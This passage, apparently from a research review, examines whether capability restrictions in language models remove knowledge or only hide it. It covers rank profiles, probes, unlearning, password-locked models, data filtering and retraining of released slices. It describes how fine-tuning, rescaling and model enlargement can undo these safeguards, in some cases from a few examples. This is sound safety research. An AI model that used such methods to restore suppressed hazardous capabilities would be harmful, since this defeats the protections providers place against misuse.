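| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 18% |
| Biology and security | 5.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 22% |
| Chemistry and security | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 27% |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 37% |

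All three single profiles lowered hazardous biology scores by almost the same amount, including the computer security profile, which left the security score unchanged. The chemistry column varies almost as little. With about 204 held-out chemistry questions, the difference between 4.5 and 5.3 points is about two questions. The largest fall in chemistry came from combining the biology and security profiles, neither of which targets chemistry. A provider that assigned these profiles to different users would in practice give them similar, mildly weakened models.

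The results only partly repeated on SmolLM2. The biology profile lowered biology accuracy by 6.1 points on the held-out half, about a quarter of the model's lead over guessing. This was the only fall clearly distinguishable from zero. The chemistry profile lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on the search half but raised it by 4.1 points on the held-out half. Adding the chemistry and security profiles to the biology one lowered biology accuracy by a further 6.9 points, but the combination also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 17.1 points, so some of the further fall in biology is probably due to a general loss of ability.

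The search found no security profile within the fluency limit for either model. To find out why, Vanagas and colleagues lowered the 84 matrices in Qwen3 one at a time to each of their nine lower ranks. Among the changes that stayed within the limit, the stronger ones reduced the margin on security questions only 36% as much as on biology and chemistry. But the full model got just 43% of the security questions right, against 68% in biology, so it had fewer correct security answers to lose. When they compared only questions the model knew, security was about as easy to suppress as biology, and chemistry was easier. This follow-up used the search half and came after the main results, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

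### Removed or masked

A profile may remove knowledge or only mask it, leaving an answer that the model works out but does not give. To tell which, Vanagas and colleagues train a probe on the final layer with the search half of the questions and score it on the held-out half. The masking gap is

(fall in the model's accuracy) − (fall in the probe's accuracy).

If the model and the probe both lose four points under a profile, the gap is zero and the knowledge has gone. If the model loses four points and the probe loses none, the gap is four points and the profile has only masked the knowledge. On held-out data, the gaps for biology and chemistry were small, and the gap for security was −5% of what pure masking would produce. On the search half, the chemistry gap had reached 53% of what pure masking would produce. The paper concludes from the held-out figures that the profiles "remove rather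 than mask".

The probes after each layer still found the knowledge at the end of the network. This is consistent with the masking gap, because the probes mainly detect what the model kept, while the gap concerns only what it lost. Under the biology profile, accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 65% to 61%. The model's output is computed from its final layer, so the answers it still gets right must be present there. "Remove" is a fair description of the small loss but misleading for the subject as a whole. The study's formal standard requires a probe to score at or near guessing, and the biology profile is nowhere near that.

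Vanagas and colleagues also tried to detect masking without looking inside the model, which would help an outside auditor with only query access. They expected that adding a second profile would often bring back a masked answer but not a removed one. Across the 13 profiles, those that lost more of their suppression this way should then have larger masking gaps. The correlation was 0.88 on the search half but −0.39 on the held-out half, which is indistinguishable from zero. Selection had inflated both quantities on the search half, so they rose and fell together. The researchers had registered the prediction before they opened the held-out data, and they report the detector as a failure.

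### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from examples, and picks the answer with the highest score. When a probe succeeds, the activations contain at least that much information about the answer, as *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) notes, provided one compares the probe's accuracy with a suitable baseline.

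The baseline is necessary because a probe can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. They also gave every word a random label and trained the same probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorizing words. A small neural network scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, so its high score was weak evidence that the activations encode grammar. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Vanagas and colleagues run a version of this control by shuffling the answers before training the probe.

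A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe is trained separately from the model, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the model's task. To learn whether the model depends on the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends such interventions for probing studies.

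A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success, and claims that knowledge has been removed depend on such failures. The information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones, in several languages. The probe may also have had too little training data. On the uncut Qwen3 model, the chemistry probe answered 34.3% of the questions correctly, while the model answered 47.8%. The final layer held more chemistry than the probe found, so a low score from this probe cannot show that the chemistry is gone.

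The format of the questions can also hide knowledge. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning, editing a trained model so that it stops showing a chosen capability. They point out that a change in how the model ranks a few answer letters is enough to make it fail a multiple-choice question. They therefore trained a decoder to write free text from the activations of a given layer, instead of a classifier to pick a letter, and tested it on material held out of its training. In one case, a model that had unlearned a set of news articles gave the year of a party as 2004, while the decoder, reading an earlier layer, gave the correct year, 2005. One unlearning method that had looked robust under linear probes leaked a great deal under this test.

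This decoder has far more adjustable parameters than a four-way classifier, so it needs an equally careful control, such as the same decoder on a model that never saw the articles. Still, the result weakens the case for removal in Qwen3, where both the model and the probe gave multiple-choice answers. The small masking gaps are good evidence against one simple kind of masking, in which the final layer still encodes the right letter in a linearly readable form, but weak evidence that free-text questions would recover nothing.

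### What the guarantees depend on

Controlling access does not require showing that any knowledge is absent. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, froze a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and added 32 private experts trained on software tool use. A trusted signal that the prompt cannot change determines whether a request runs through the private experts or the original ones. In 64 adversarial scenarios, the system denied access 96 times, and no private expert ran in any of those cases. With access, the model completed 72.0% of tasks correctly on one tool-use test, compared with 50.7% without it. On another test, access made no real difference.

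Huang and Singh can check their guarantee exactly, because it concerns only which parameters run. The guarantee protects only what the provider adds later, so any hazardous knowledge in the original model stays available to everyone. They also don't claim that the original model lacks the skills they taught to the private experts.

Rank profiles restrict existing knowledge, but Vanagas and colleagues guarantee accuracy only on average over a stated set of questions, and one dangerous answer can matter more than the average. The gateway must also identify users correctly, since anyone who borrows a trusted user's account gets that user's profile.

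All of these guarantees assume query access, since anyone who held the weights could set all 84 sites back to full rank.

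## Does fine-tuning restore a hidden capability faster than it teaches a missing one?

Someone who holds all the weights of a rank-limited model can raise the ranks instead of fine-tuning it. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, the highest setting is exactly the trained model, so raising the ranks would restore everything without data or training. To withhold anything, the developer would have to delete the rows and columns that the lower ranks leave out before the model is published, which would make the release a slice.

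Fine-tuning matters when the model has no such setting. Before publishing a model, a developer can use refusal training or unlearning to suppress a capability the model already has. This usually hides the capability but leaves its basis in the model's parameters. The developer can also prevent the model from ever learning the capability, which leaves it missing. In most experiments, fine-tuning restores hidden capabilities much faster than it teaches missing ones, sometimes after a handful of examples. But this is not guaranteed, and the difference may be smaller than the best-known results suggest.

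### Measuring recovery

Recovery is easiest to compare as a share of the lost performance:

recovery = (P_after − P_restricted) / (P_original − P_restricted),

where the three P's are the model's scores after fine-tuning, before fine-tuning, and before the developer restricted it. If a model solved 90% of a set of problems originally, 40% after the restriction and 65% after someone fine-tuned it, the recovery is 25/50, or 50%. This number means little without the budget of data and computing behind it. A restriction that loses half its effect to eight examples is much weaker than one that loses half to 300 million tokens.

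Deeb and Roger (2024) use a different formula in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They divide the restricted model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model gets 80% on four-option questions, a restricted model that only guesses, and so gets 25%, would have a recovery rate of 31%, whereas the formula above would give zero.

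A recovery test also needs a control, a similar model that never had the capability. Fine-tuning can teach an ability as well as restore one, so a model that regains an ability after 500 examples may have learned it from those examples. If the control needs 50,000 examples to reach the same level, most of the ability was still in the restricted model. If the control also needs 500, the restriction worked about as well as never teaching the ability. Deeb and Roger criticize earlier tests of relearning speed for lacking this control.

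In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) erased the entries for 140 names in a small model's token table, which cut its recall of related facts to 6%. Copying in the entries from another model raised recall to 82%. The same transplant raised recall from 3% to 60% in a model whose training text had left those names out, so the copied entries had brought much of the knowledge with them. Without this comparison, the recovery to 82% could have been mistaken for evidence that most of the knowledge had survived elsewhere in the network.

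### The wrapper hypothesis

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did much to develop the idea that fine-tuning hides abilities instead of deleting them. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer mainly to count how often the letter "a" appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings in which "b" always appeared once more than "a". A model can solve this task by counting "a" as before and adding one. When the original training had included few examples of counting "b", the fine-tuned models seemed to do roughly this. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count "a".

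Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an intact ability a wrapper. They found similar behavior in models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then fine-tuned them again to write twists, and compared them with a control whose original training had contained no twists. Most of the suppressed models still wrote twists fairly often before the second fine-tuning, which makes them hard to compare with the control, but two started from the same level as the control.

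| Share of stories with a twist | Before | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, first version | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed, second version | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models had a clear head start, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Fine-tuning therefore restored a hidden ability faster than it taught a missing one, though it did both. The figures are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories.

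### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities in models to test how easily fine-tuning could recover them. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these models without the password.

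On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Fine-tuning on one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. So a user may be able to undo a restriction on a dangerous task without any examples of that task.

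Users who can check answers may not need good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the locked model's programming ability by rewarding only correct answers. This method worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward.

These models are close to the easiest possible case for recovery. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained most of them to be good at the task, then added the lock to the finished model, and during locking the models kept using the ability whenever the password was present. In a toy experiment with 18-million-parameter models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. Both needed little data, but the difference suggests that recovery depends on how a restriction got into the weights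 as well as on whether the ability is there.

### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning is meant to go further than a lock by removing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested this with a design that mostly avoids reteaching the model what it unlearned. They chose facts so that knowing one doesn't help to guess another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into two groups. They made a model unlearn both groups, retrained it on the first and tested it on the second. Learning the first group doesn't help a model guess the second, so any improvement on the second must come from knowledge that survived the unlearning.

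One study applied three unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, retrained the resulting models on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. On knowledge from the original training, the retrained models scored at least 88% as high as the original model did after the same retraining. Even when the study strengthened one method until the model's accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the facts it was supposed to lose.

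The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy with the same retraining, so these methods had left almost nothing to recover. This fits the wrapper hypothesis, since fine-tuning may have stored the birthdays superficially enough for more fine-tuning to delete them. Developers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts, as some studies do, may therefore greatly overestimate how well it works on a subject like virology, which a model learns throughout its training.

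Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test could miss facts that are still in the weights. If a method hid each fact separately, retraining on the first group might not reveal the second. They built a model that hid some invented birthdays but still gave others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. Real unlearning methods could still hide facts in ways that this experiment did not imitate. The test also doesn't work for skills, because a skill such as programming can't be split into two unrelated halves.

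### Reflection's tests

Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, tested skills as well as facts in November 2026. They tried to remove the programming language Perl from Qwen3-8B while keeping Python, Bash and general language ability. They chose Perl as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill and graded the model by running its programs. They counted an edit as clean if it removed at least half of the model's Perl performance, lowered its Python and Bash scores by less than ten percentage points each, and barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text.

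Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles a model's internal activations on the unwanted material, here Perl, and holds them steady on everything else. Editing a single layer produced a clean result in all five runs, while wider edits did so in at most two of five. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps, a drop so fast that it is hard to stop at a chosen point. Other such runs damaged Bash before they had removed enough Perl.

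All five clean checkpoints then regained at least half of their lost performance from eight training examples. Proud and Fram had required a loss of at least 56% to allow for measurement error. A model that just met this requirement would have kept 44% of its original Perl performance and returned to at least 72%. They had no control model that had never learned Perl. Eight programs could hardly teach a language from nothing, but a model that knows Python and Bash, and still writes some working Perl, might learn quickly from them. Most of the regained skill was probably hidden rather than newly learned, but the experiment cannot show exactly how much.

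Refusal training also left facts in the model that ordinary questions did not reveal. Proud and Fram trained two copies of the model to refuse geography questions, and to give a plausible wrong place name if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. The researchers also took lists of candidate answers from a much smaller model and asked the copies about each candidate in turn. When a list contained the right answer, the copies picked it out 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

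RMU left a similar gap. In the eight runs that edited the deepest layer tested, the models chose the right sentence completion only 47% to 60% of the time, but they identified the right answer every time when asked yes-or-no questions about the same facts. These edits also damaged other abilities beyond the allowed limits, so heavy damage to a model does not mean the targeted knowledge is gone.

A model that can only recognize an answer is less useful than one that can produce it, because the user has to supply the candidates. Over all 159 geography questions, including those where the list of candidates lacked the right answer, the restricted models picked correctly 83.7% of the time. Taking the smaller model's most frequent suggestion was correct 85.2% of the time, so the surviving knowledge gave a user no advantage over the smaller model here. It could be more useful on a subject where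 good candidates are easy to list but hard to tell apart.

Proud and Fram also found that measured recovery can depend on the number format of the weights. Developers usually train in a precise format and publish in a coarser one, and the rounding can erase small changes to the weights. In the gentlest recovery runs, rounding erased about 82% of the regained Perl performance, while stronger runs kept nearly all of it. Rounding is therefore no defense against recovery, but a recovery test should use the format in which people will run the model.

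They conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their evidence covers harmless subjects and models of 67 million to 8 billion parameters, and larger models could behave differently. But their result agrees with Deeb and Roger's, which came from different methods and a different model.

### Models that never learned the subject

Data filtering leaves a subject out of the training data, so the knowledge doesn't have to be removed later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered text and some on text without material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list, which removed 8% to 9% of documents. A more selective version sent these documents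 to a small classifier for review. Even when they used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

| Test, before any fine-tuning | Unfiltered | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
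| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% on both biology tests. The filtered model did no better than that when it had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On the multiple-choice version, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

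O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted substantially for the full 10,000 steps, whereas fine-tuning had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. They also applied circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of hazardous text, to the unfiltered model. This let them compare missing knowledge with hidden knowledge in models with the same design and amount of training, and the model missing the knowledge resisted fine-tuning better.

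The circuit-broken and filtered models differed most clearly after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. General articles can teach a model very little about hazardous biology, so the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must already have been in their weights. Ordinary users could therefore remove circuit breaking without meaning to.

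The filtered models' resistance is large only compared with earlier results. The fine-tuning text was less than 0.06% as long as the original training text, and each run took about 17 hours on two data-center GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much, and that someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The difficulty of getting data would protect a subject with few publications much better than one covered by thousands of open papers.

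Filtering also leaves the general ability to understand biology intact, so the filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking stopped them from using the passage this way. The two safeguards worked better together, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage at once. Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of behavior, since models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and much less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply.

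### Why absent information does not guarantee slow recovery

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing a model contains no information about a dangerous subject is not enough to certify it as safe. The paper measures information as the mutual information between the model's outputs and the right answers, which is zero if seeing the outputs would not help even a perfect decoder guess the answers.

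Their counterexample has one parameter, a. The input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the right answer is x itself, and the model outputs a · x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. The squared error is the same for both inputs:

L(a) = ½(a − 1)².

The slope of this function is a − 1, and each step of gradient descent subtracts the slope times a step size from a. At a = 0 the slope is −1, so one step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is right every time. The model contained no information about the answer, but it learned the task in one step because x was already its input and it only had to output x.

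Adding a second parameter shows how models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds. Let the output be a · b · x. With a = 0, the output is zero whatever b is. The first step of gradient descent then changes a in proportion to b and does not change b.

| Released parameters | Output before training | Output after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | x |
| a = 0, b = 0.1 | 0 | 0.01x |
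| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model has learned the task. The second has covered 1% of the distance, but its slowness is not real protection, since a step a hundred times larger would teach it the task at once. The third will never move under this kind of training, because both slopes are zero, but anyone can edit b by hand. No test of the outputs could have distinguished the three models before training.

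Recovery can also slow down while the model still holds all the information. Suppose a model has a single parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the label of each training example. One example has a secret label of +1 or −1, and all the others have a label of 0. If the secret example comes last, the parameter ends at +0.5 or −0.5. If four others follow it, the parameter ends at about +0.03 or −0.03. The sign gives the secret label in both cases, but the second model starts further from the right output and needs more training to reach it.

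A filtered language model could resemble the one-parameter example. It has never read about a particular virus, but it has learned general biology, which may make new facts about the virus easy to learn. The proof shows only that the absence of information does not by itself rule out this resemblance, so a guarantee also needs some limit on how fast the model can learn.

A hidden capability can even take longer to recover than a missing one takes to learn. Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles by topic, then scrubbed its ability to tell world news from business news. Retraining the scrubbed model took 252 steps on average, while a control that had never learned any of the topics needed only 75. A randomly initialized model did not learn the task within 1,000 steps.

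The control was not a close match, since it was also much worse at the topics the scrubbed model had kept. Still, the scrubbed model's slowness seems to have come largely from how its weights were scaled. Transformers, like the two-parameter model, can be rescaled without changing any output, in their case by multiplying certain attention weights by a number and dividing others by it. In the only run that tested this, rescaling cut the scrubbed model's recovery time from 280 steps to 25.

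### A second test of the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues also rescaled two 6.9-billion-parameter models from O'Brien and colleagues, the unfiltered one and the one with the strictest filter. They fine-tuned each for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions and tested it on 100 others. The table gives the median number of steps over three runs and the average for everything else.

| Model | Steps to 60% accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
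|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered model and ended up almost 15 points behind it on held-out questions. After rescaling, it matched the unfiltered model on the training questions and closed more than half of the gap on the held-out questions. The slowed unfiltered model took longer than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues say in their introduction that O'Brien and colleagues' tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization".

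That goes further than their data supports. The reversal compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that they had deliberately slowed down, and an attacker could undo the slowing as easily as they had introduced it. Security depends on how fast each model learns in its most favorable form. Although they did not try to speed up the unfiltered model, it stayed six points ahead of the faster filtered model on held-out questions. With three runs and 100 test questions, that gap could be chance or a real benefit of filtering.

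The test also ran for only 293 steps, against 10,000 in the original, and used the benchmark's own questions instead of scientific papers, including questions that a model can answer without knowing any biology. The filtered model's 45.3% and the slowed model's 42.7% are no better than the 46% from always picking the longest answer, so some of what the models learned may have been how to take the test. The exact mathematics of rescaling applies only to the simplest form of gradient descent, and other training methods need their own analysis.

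In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues more cautiously limit the reversal to these runs and this budget, and write that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attacker down. Their main point, that a developer cannot infer slow recovery from missing information, rests on a proof, so the experiment's weaknesses do not undermine it. A tester has to measure recovery, after first trying to make the model as easy to train as possible. Even then, the result only shows how far the attempted attacks got, and a better attack may get further.

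## Can a slice released on its own be trained back to the full model's level?

Someone who receives only a slice can train it further, or enlarge it and train the result. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that starts from a nested slice alone and measures how much training it needs to reach the full model's level. The closest evidence comes from work on retraining models after pruning (cutting out their less useful parts), enlarging small models to save on training, and rebuilding layers that a vendor has withheld. This work suggests that regaining all of the full model's general ability would take a large share of the original pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text), but that regaining ability in one subject might take very little training.

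### Two goals with very different costs

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, estimate the arithmetic in a training run as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters used for each token. The table applies the formula to five runs. The second is the run in which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on papers about the missing subject, and the other four are hypothetical.

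| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning run on a slice | 2 billion | 0.5 million | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Further training on a broad subject | 2 billion | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Short training of an enlarged slice | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Pretraining the full model | 4 billion | 8 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ |

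The last run needs 32 million times as much arithmetic as the first. A GPU that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the first in 15 seconds and the last in 15 years, though a thousand such GPUs could finish the last in about six days. The first row shows only how little compute a small run needs. Its half a million tokens, the length of a few novels, may not be enough to teach the slice what the recipient wants.

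### Training the slice at its present size

Pruning often ruins a network's accuracy at first, but a little retraining brings much of it back. In *Tensor network compressibility of convolutional models* (2024), heavy cuts left small image classifiers no better than untrained ones, yet the classifiers regained their original accuracy within a few passes through the training data. The cuts spared some layers, which may have helped.

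A slice is unlikely to recover like this. Pruning had damaged those classifiers, whereas a nested slice has already learned to work without the outer parameters, so it has no such damage to repair. Taghibakhshi and colleagues trained the smaller Star Elastic models on 160 billion tokens, and the models still fell short of their parent. Someone who received one of them would start where this retraining ended.

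Pruning researchers also usually consider a pruned model successful even if it doesn't match the original. *Sheared LLaMA* (2023), for example, compares its pruned and retrained language models with other models of the same reduced size.

What remains is mostly a limit set by size. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, describe a model's prediction error L with a standard formula,

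L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is the error that no model can avoid. More text shrinks only the last term, so a model with N parameters cannot get below E + A/N^α however long it trains. If α were 0.3, doubling the parameters would shrink the middle term by about 19%.

A recipient with better data than the developer's could exceed this ceiling, because the formula's constants depend on the training data and method. The formula also describes average error on general text, and a model that gives up some of its other abilities may improve on one subject well beyond what that average would suggest.

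Extra capacity during training can help a pruned model recover, even if the final model stays small. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) argues that recovery depends on whether the retrained part can approximate what the pruning removed. Its method enlarges that part during training, then merges the additions back into a compact module. But the merged module still has to fit the final size, and the method trains it to match the original model's behavior, which the holder of a slice may not be able to observe.

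### Putting neurons back

The recipient can get past the ceiling by making the slice bigger. In the basic *MatFormer* design, a slice lacks only some of the full model's feed-forward neurons. The recipient can add new neurons with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These add nothing to the layer's output at first, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the slice. The first training step changes their outgoing weights, and they start to contribute.

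A slice is in one respect a better base for adding neurons than an ordinary small model is. The full model is the slice plus the deleted neurons, so at least one set of values for the new neurons would restore the full model without changing the weights the recipient already has. For an ordinary small model, such values are not guaranteed to exist.

The recipient still has to find those values. The deleted neurons learned theirs from the training text, so the recipient needs that text or something equally informative. In a similar setup, *Elastoformer* (2026) prunes an image network to a small core, then grows it back in stages, freezing the inherited weights and training only the added ones. But the added weights start from the values that pruning removed, while the recipient would have to start from random numbers.

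*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced a different way to widen a network, which is to copy existing neurons and divide their outgoing weights among the copies. For example, a neuron with an outgoing weight of 4 becomes two identical neurons with outgoing weights of 2. The network's output stays the same, and adding a little random noise to the copies lets them learn different things.

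Their main test resembles restoring a slice. They built an image classifier in which most layers had 30% of their usual parameters, trained it, widened it to full size and trained it again. It reached the same accuracy as a full-size network trained from scratch, but sooner. They conclude that a network's size governs how accurate it can become, and that starting from a smaller network does no lasting harm. However, they used the whole labeled training set in both stages, and the small network had never been part of a larger one.

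Language models also make use of added parameters. *Scaling Smart* (Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) doubled the width of a 1-billion-parameter model by copying its weights into a 2.9-billion-parameter one. Copies add no new directions, so the enlarged matrices started with at most half their possible rank. After training, their rank was about as high as in a model trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues enlarged a 17-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to 70 billion, and the larger model beat the original by 3 points on average even when the original got the same total compute.

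### How much pretraining a small model saves

Samragh and colleagues enlarged three open models about three- to fourfold. The enlarged models reached the final accuracy of randomly initialized models of the same size 2.2 to 4 times faster. The runs were still long, with the 2.9-billion-parameter model training on about 250 billion tokens, or roughly 4.4 × 10²¹ operations.

The holder of a slice also has a harder target than Samragh and colleagues did. They compared their models with others trained on the same limited budget, whereas the full model may have been trained on trillions of tokens. Two later studies suggest that the saving shrinks as training gets longer.

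Mallik and colleagues trained language models of 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Doubling a model's size gave the most reliable savings, and beyond some growth factor, training from scratch worked just as well. Growing an existing slice to the full model is well within the useful range, since the full model is about 1.5 times the size of the smallest slice in the largest *MatFormer* language model, and Gemma 3n grows from 5 to 8 billion parameters. But the savings were clearest below 20 tokens of further training per parameter, and the illustrative full model has 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times that number.

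Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, offer an explanation based on more than 450 training runs. They found that the error after growth follows

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E,

where D₁ is the number of tokens the small model had trained on and D₂ is the number after enlargement. A larger D₁ gives the enlarged model a lower error to start from, but it also moves the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each further token helps less. Suppose that the exponent goes from −0.10 to −0.05. Doubling D₂ then removes about 3% of the avoidable error instead of about 7%. When Liew and Kato grew a model from half a billion to a billion parameters, it led at first, but a model trained from scratch eventually overtook it. This matters for nested slices because the innermost parameters get more training than any others.

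Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that a longer-trained small model is a better base. They enlarged a 3-billion-parameter model to 6 billion at various points in its training, then trained each enlarged model with the same additional compute. Training from scratch gave an average accuracy of 38.8%, enlarging an early checkpoint gave 42.1%, and enlarging a late one gave 49.0%. The two results are compatible if a well-trained model starts far ahead but improves slowly, since it would then be better after a little further training and could be worse after a lot.

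Wang and colleagues also compared the methods on total compute, including the compute already used to train the small model. By this measure, growing the small model was about as good as training from scratch, as long as the further compute was at least of the same order of magnitude as the original. Training a 2-billion-parameter slice on 8 trillion tokens would have taken about 10²³ operations, so its holder would need roughly that many again.

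The most optimistic figure comes from *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025). Its models start with one layer or none, gain the rest after 80% of the training steps, and use about 20% of the usual compute. For the illustrative pretraining run, that would be 3.8 × 10²² operations. The largest reduction that Samragh and colleagues found, a factor of four, would give 4.8 × 10²². Full recovery of the illustrative model would therefore take very roughly 4 × 10²² to 10²³ operations, which is less compute than starting again but still millions of times as much as the small fine-tuning run.

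Companies already enlarge models that others have released. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes duplicating some layers of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to reach 15 billion parameters, then training the result on 100 billion tokens, which took about 9 × 10²¹ operations. Mistral had not published its training data, so the developers used an open collection of text instead. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) reports enlarging Meta's Llama 3 70B in depth and width.

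These projects also show that the recipient doesn't have to rebuild what the developer deleted. The Apriel developers first tried adding feed-forward neurons, which are what a *MatFormer* slice lacks, but training was highly unstable at the start, so they added layers instead. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) cites earlier work in which adding layers also worked better than adding width. So even if a slice's missing neurons are hard to relearn, a developer can't assume the slice is safe.

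### Rebuilding withheld layers

Some vendors want to install a model on a customer's machines without handing over all of it. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a design that runs a few layers inside secure hardware and gives the customer the rest. To test its security, they made a copy of the model with random weights in the withheld layers and trained it on the complete model's answers to about 51,000 questions and instructions. The table gives the copy's score as a percentage of the original's, averaged over a range of benchmarks.

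| Model | Last layer withheld | First one or two layers withheld | Everything withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

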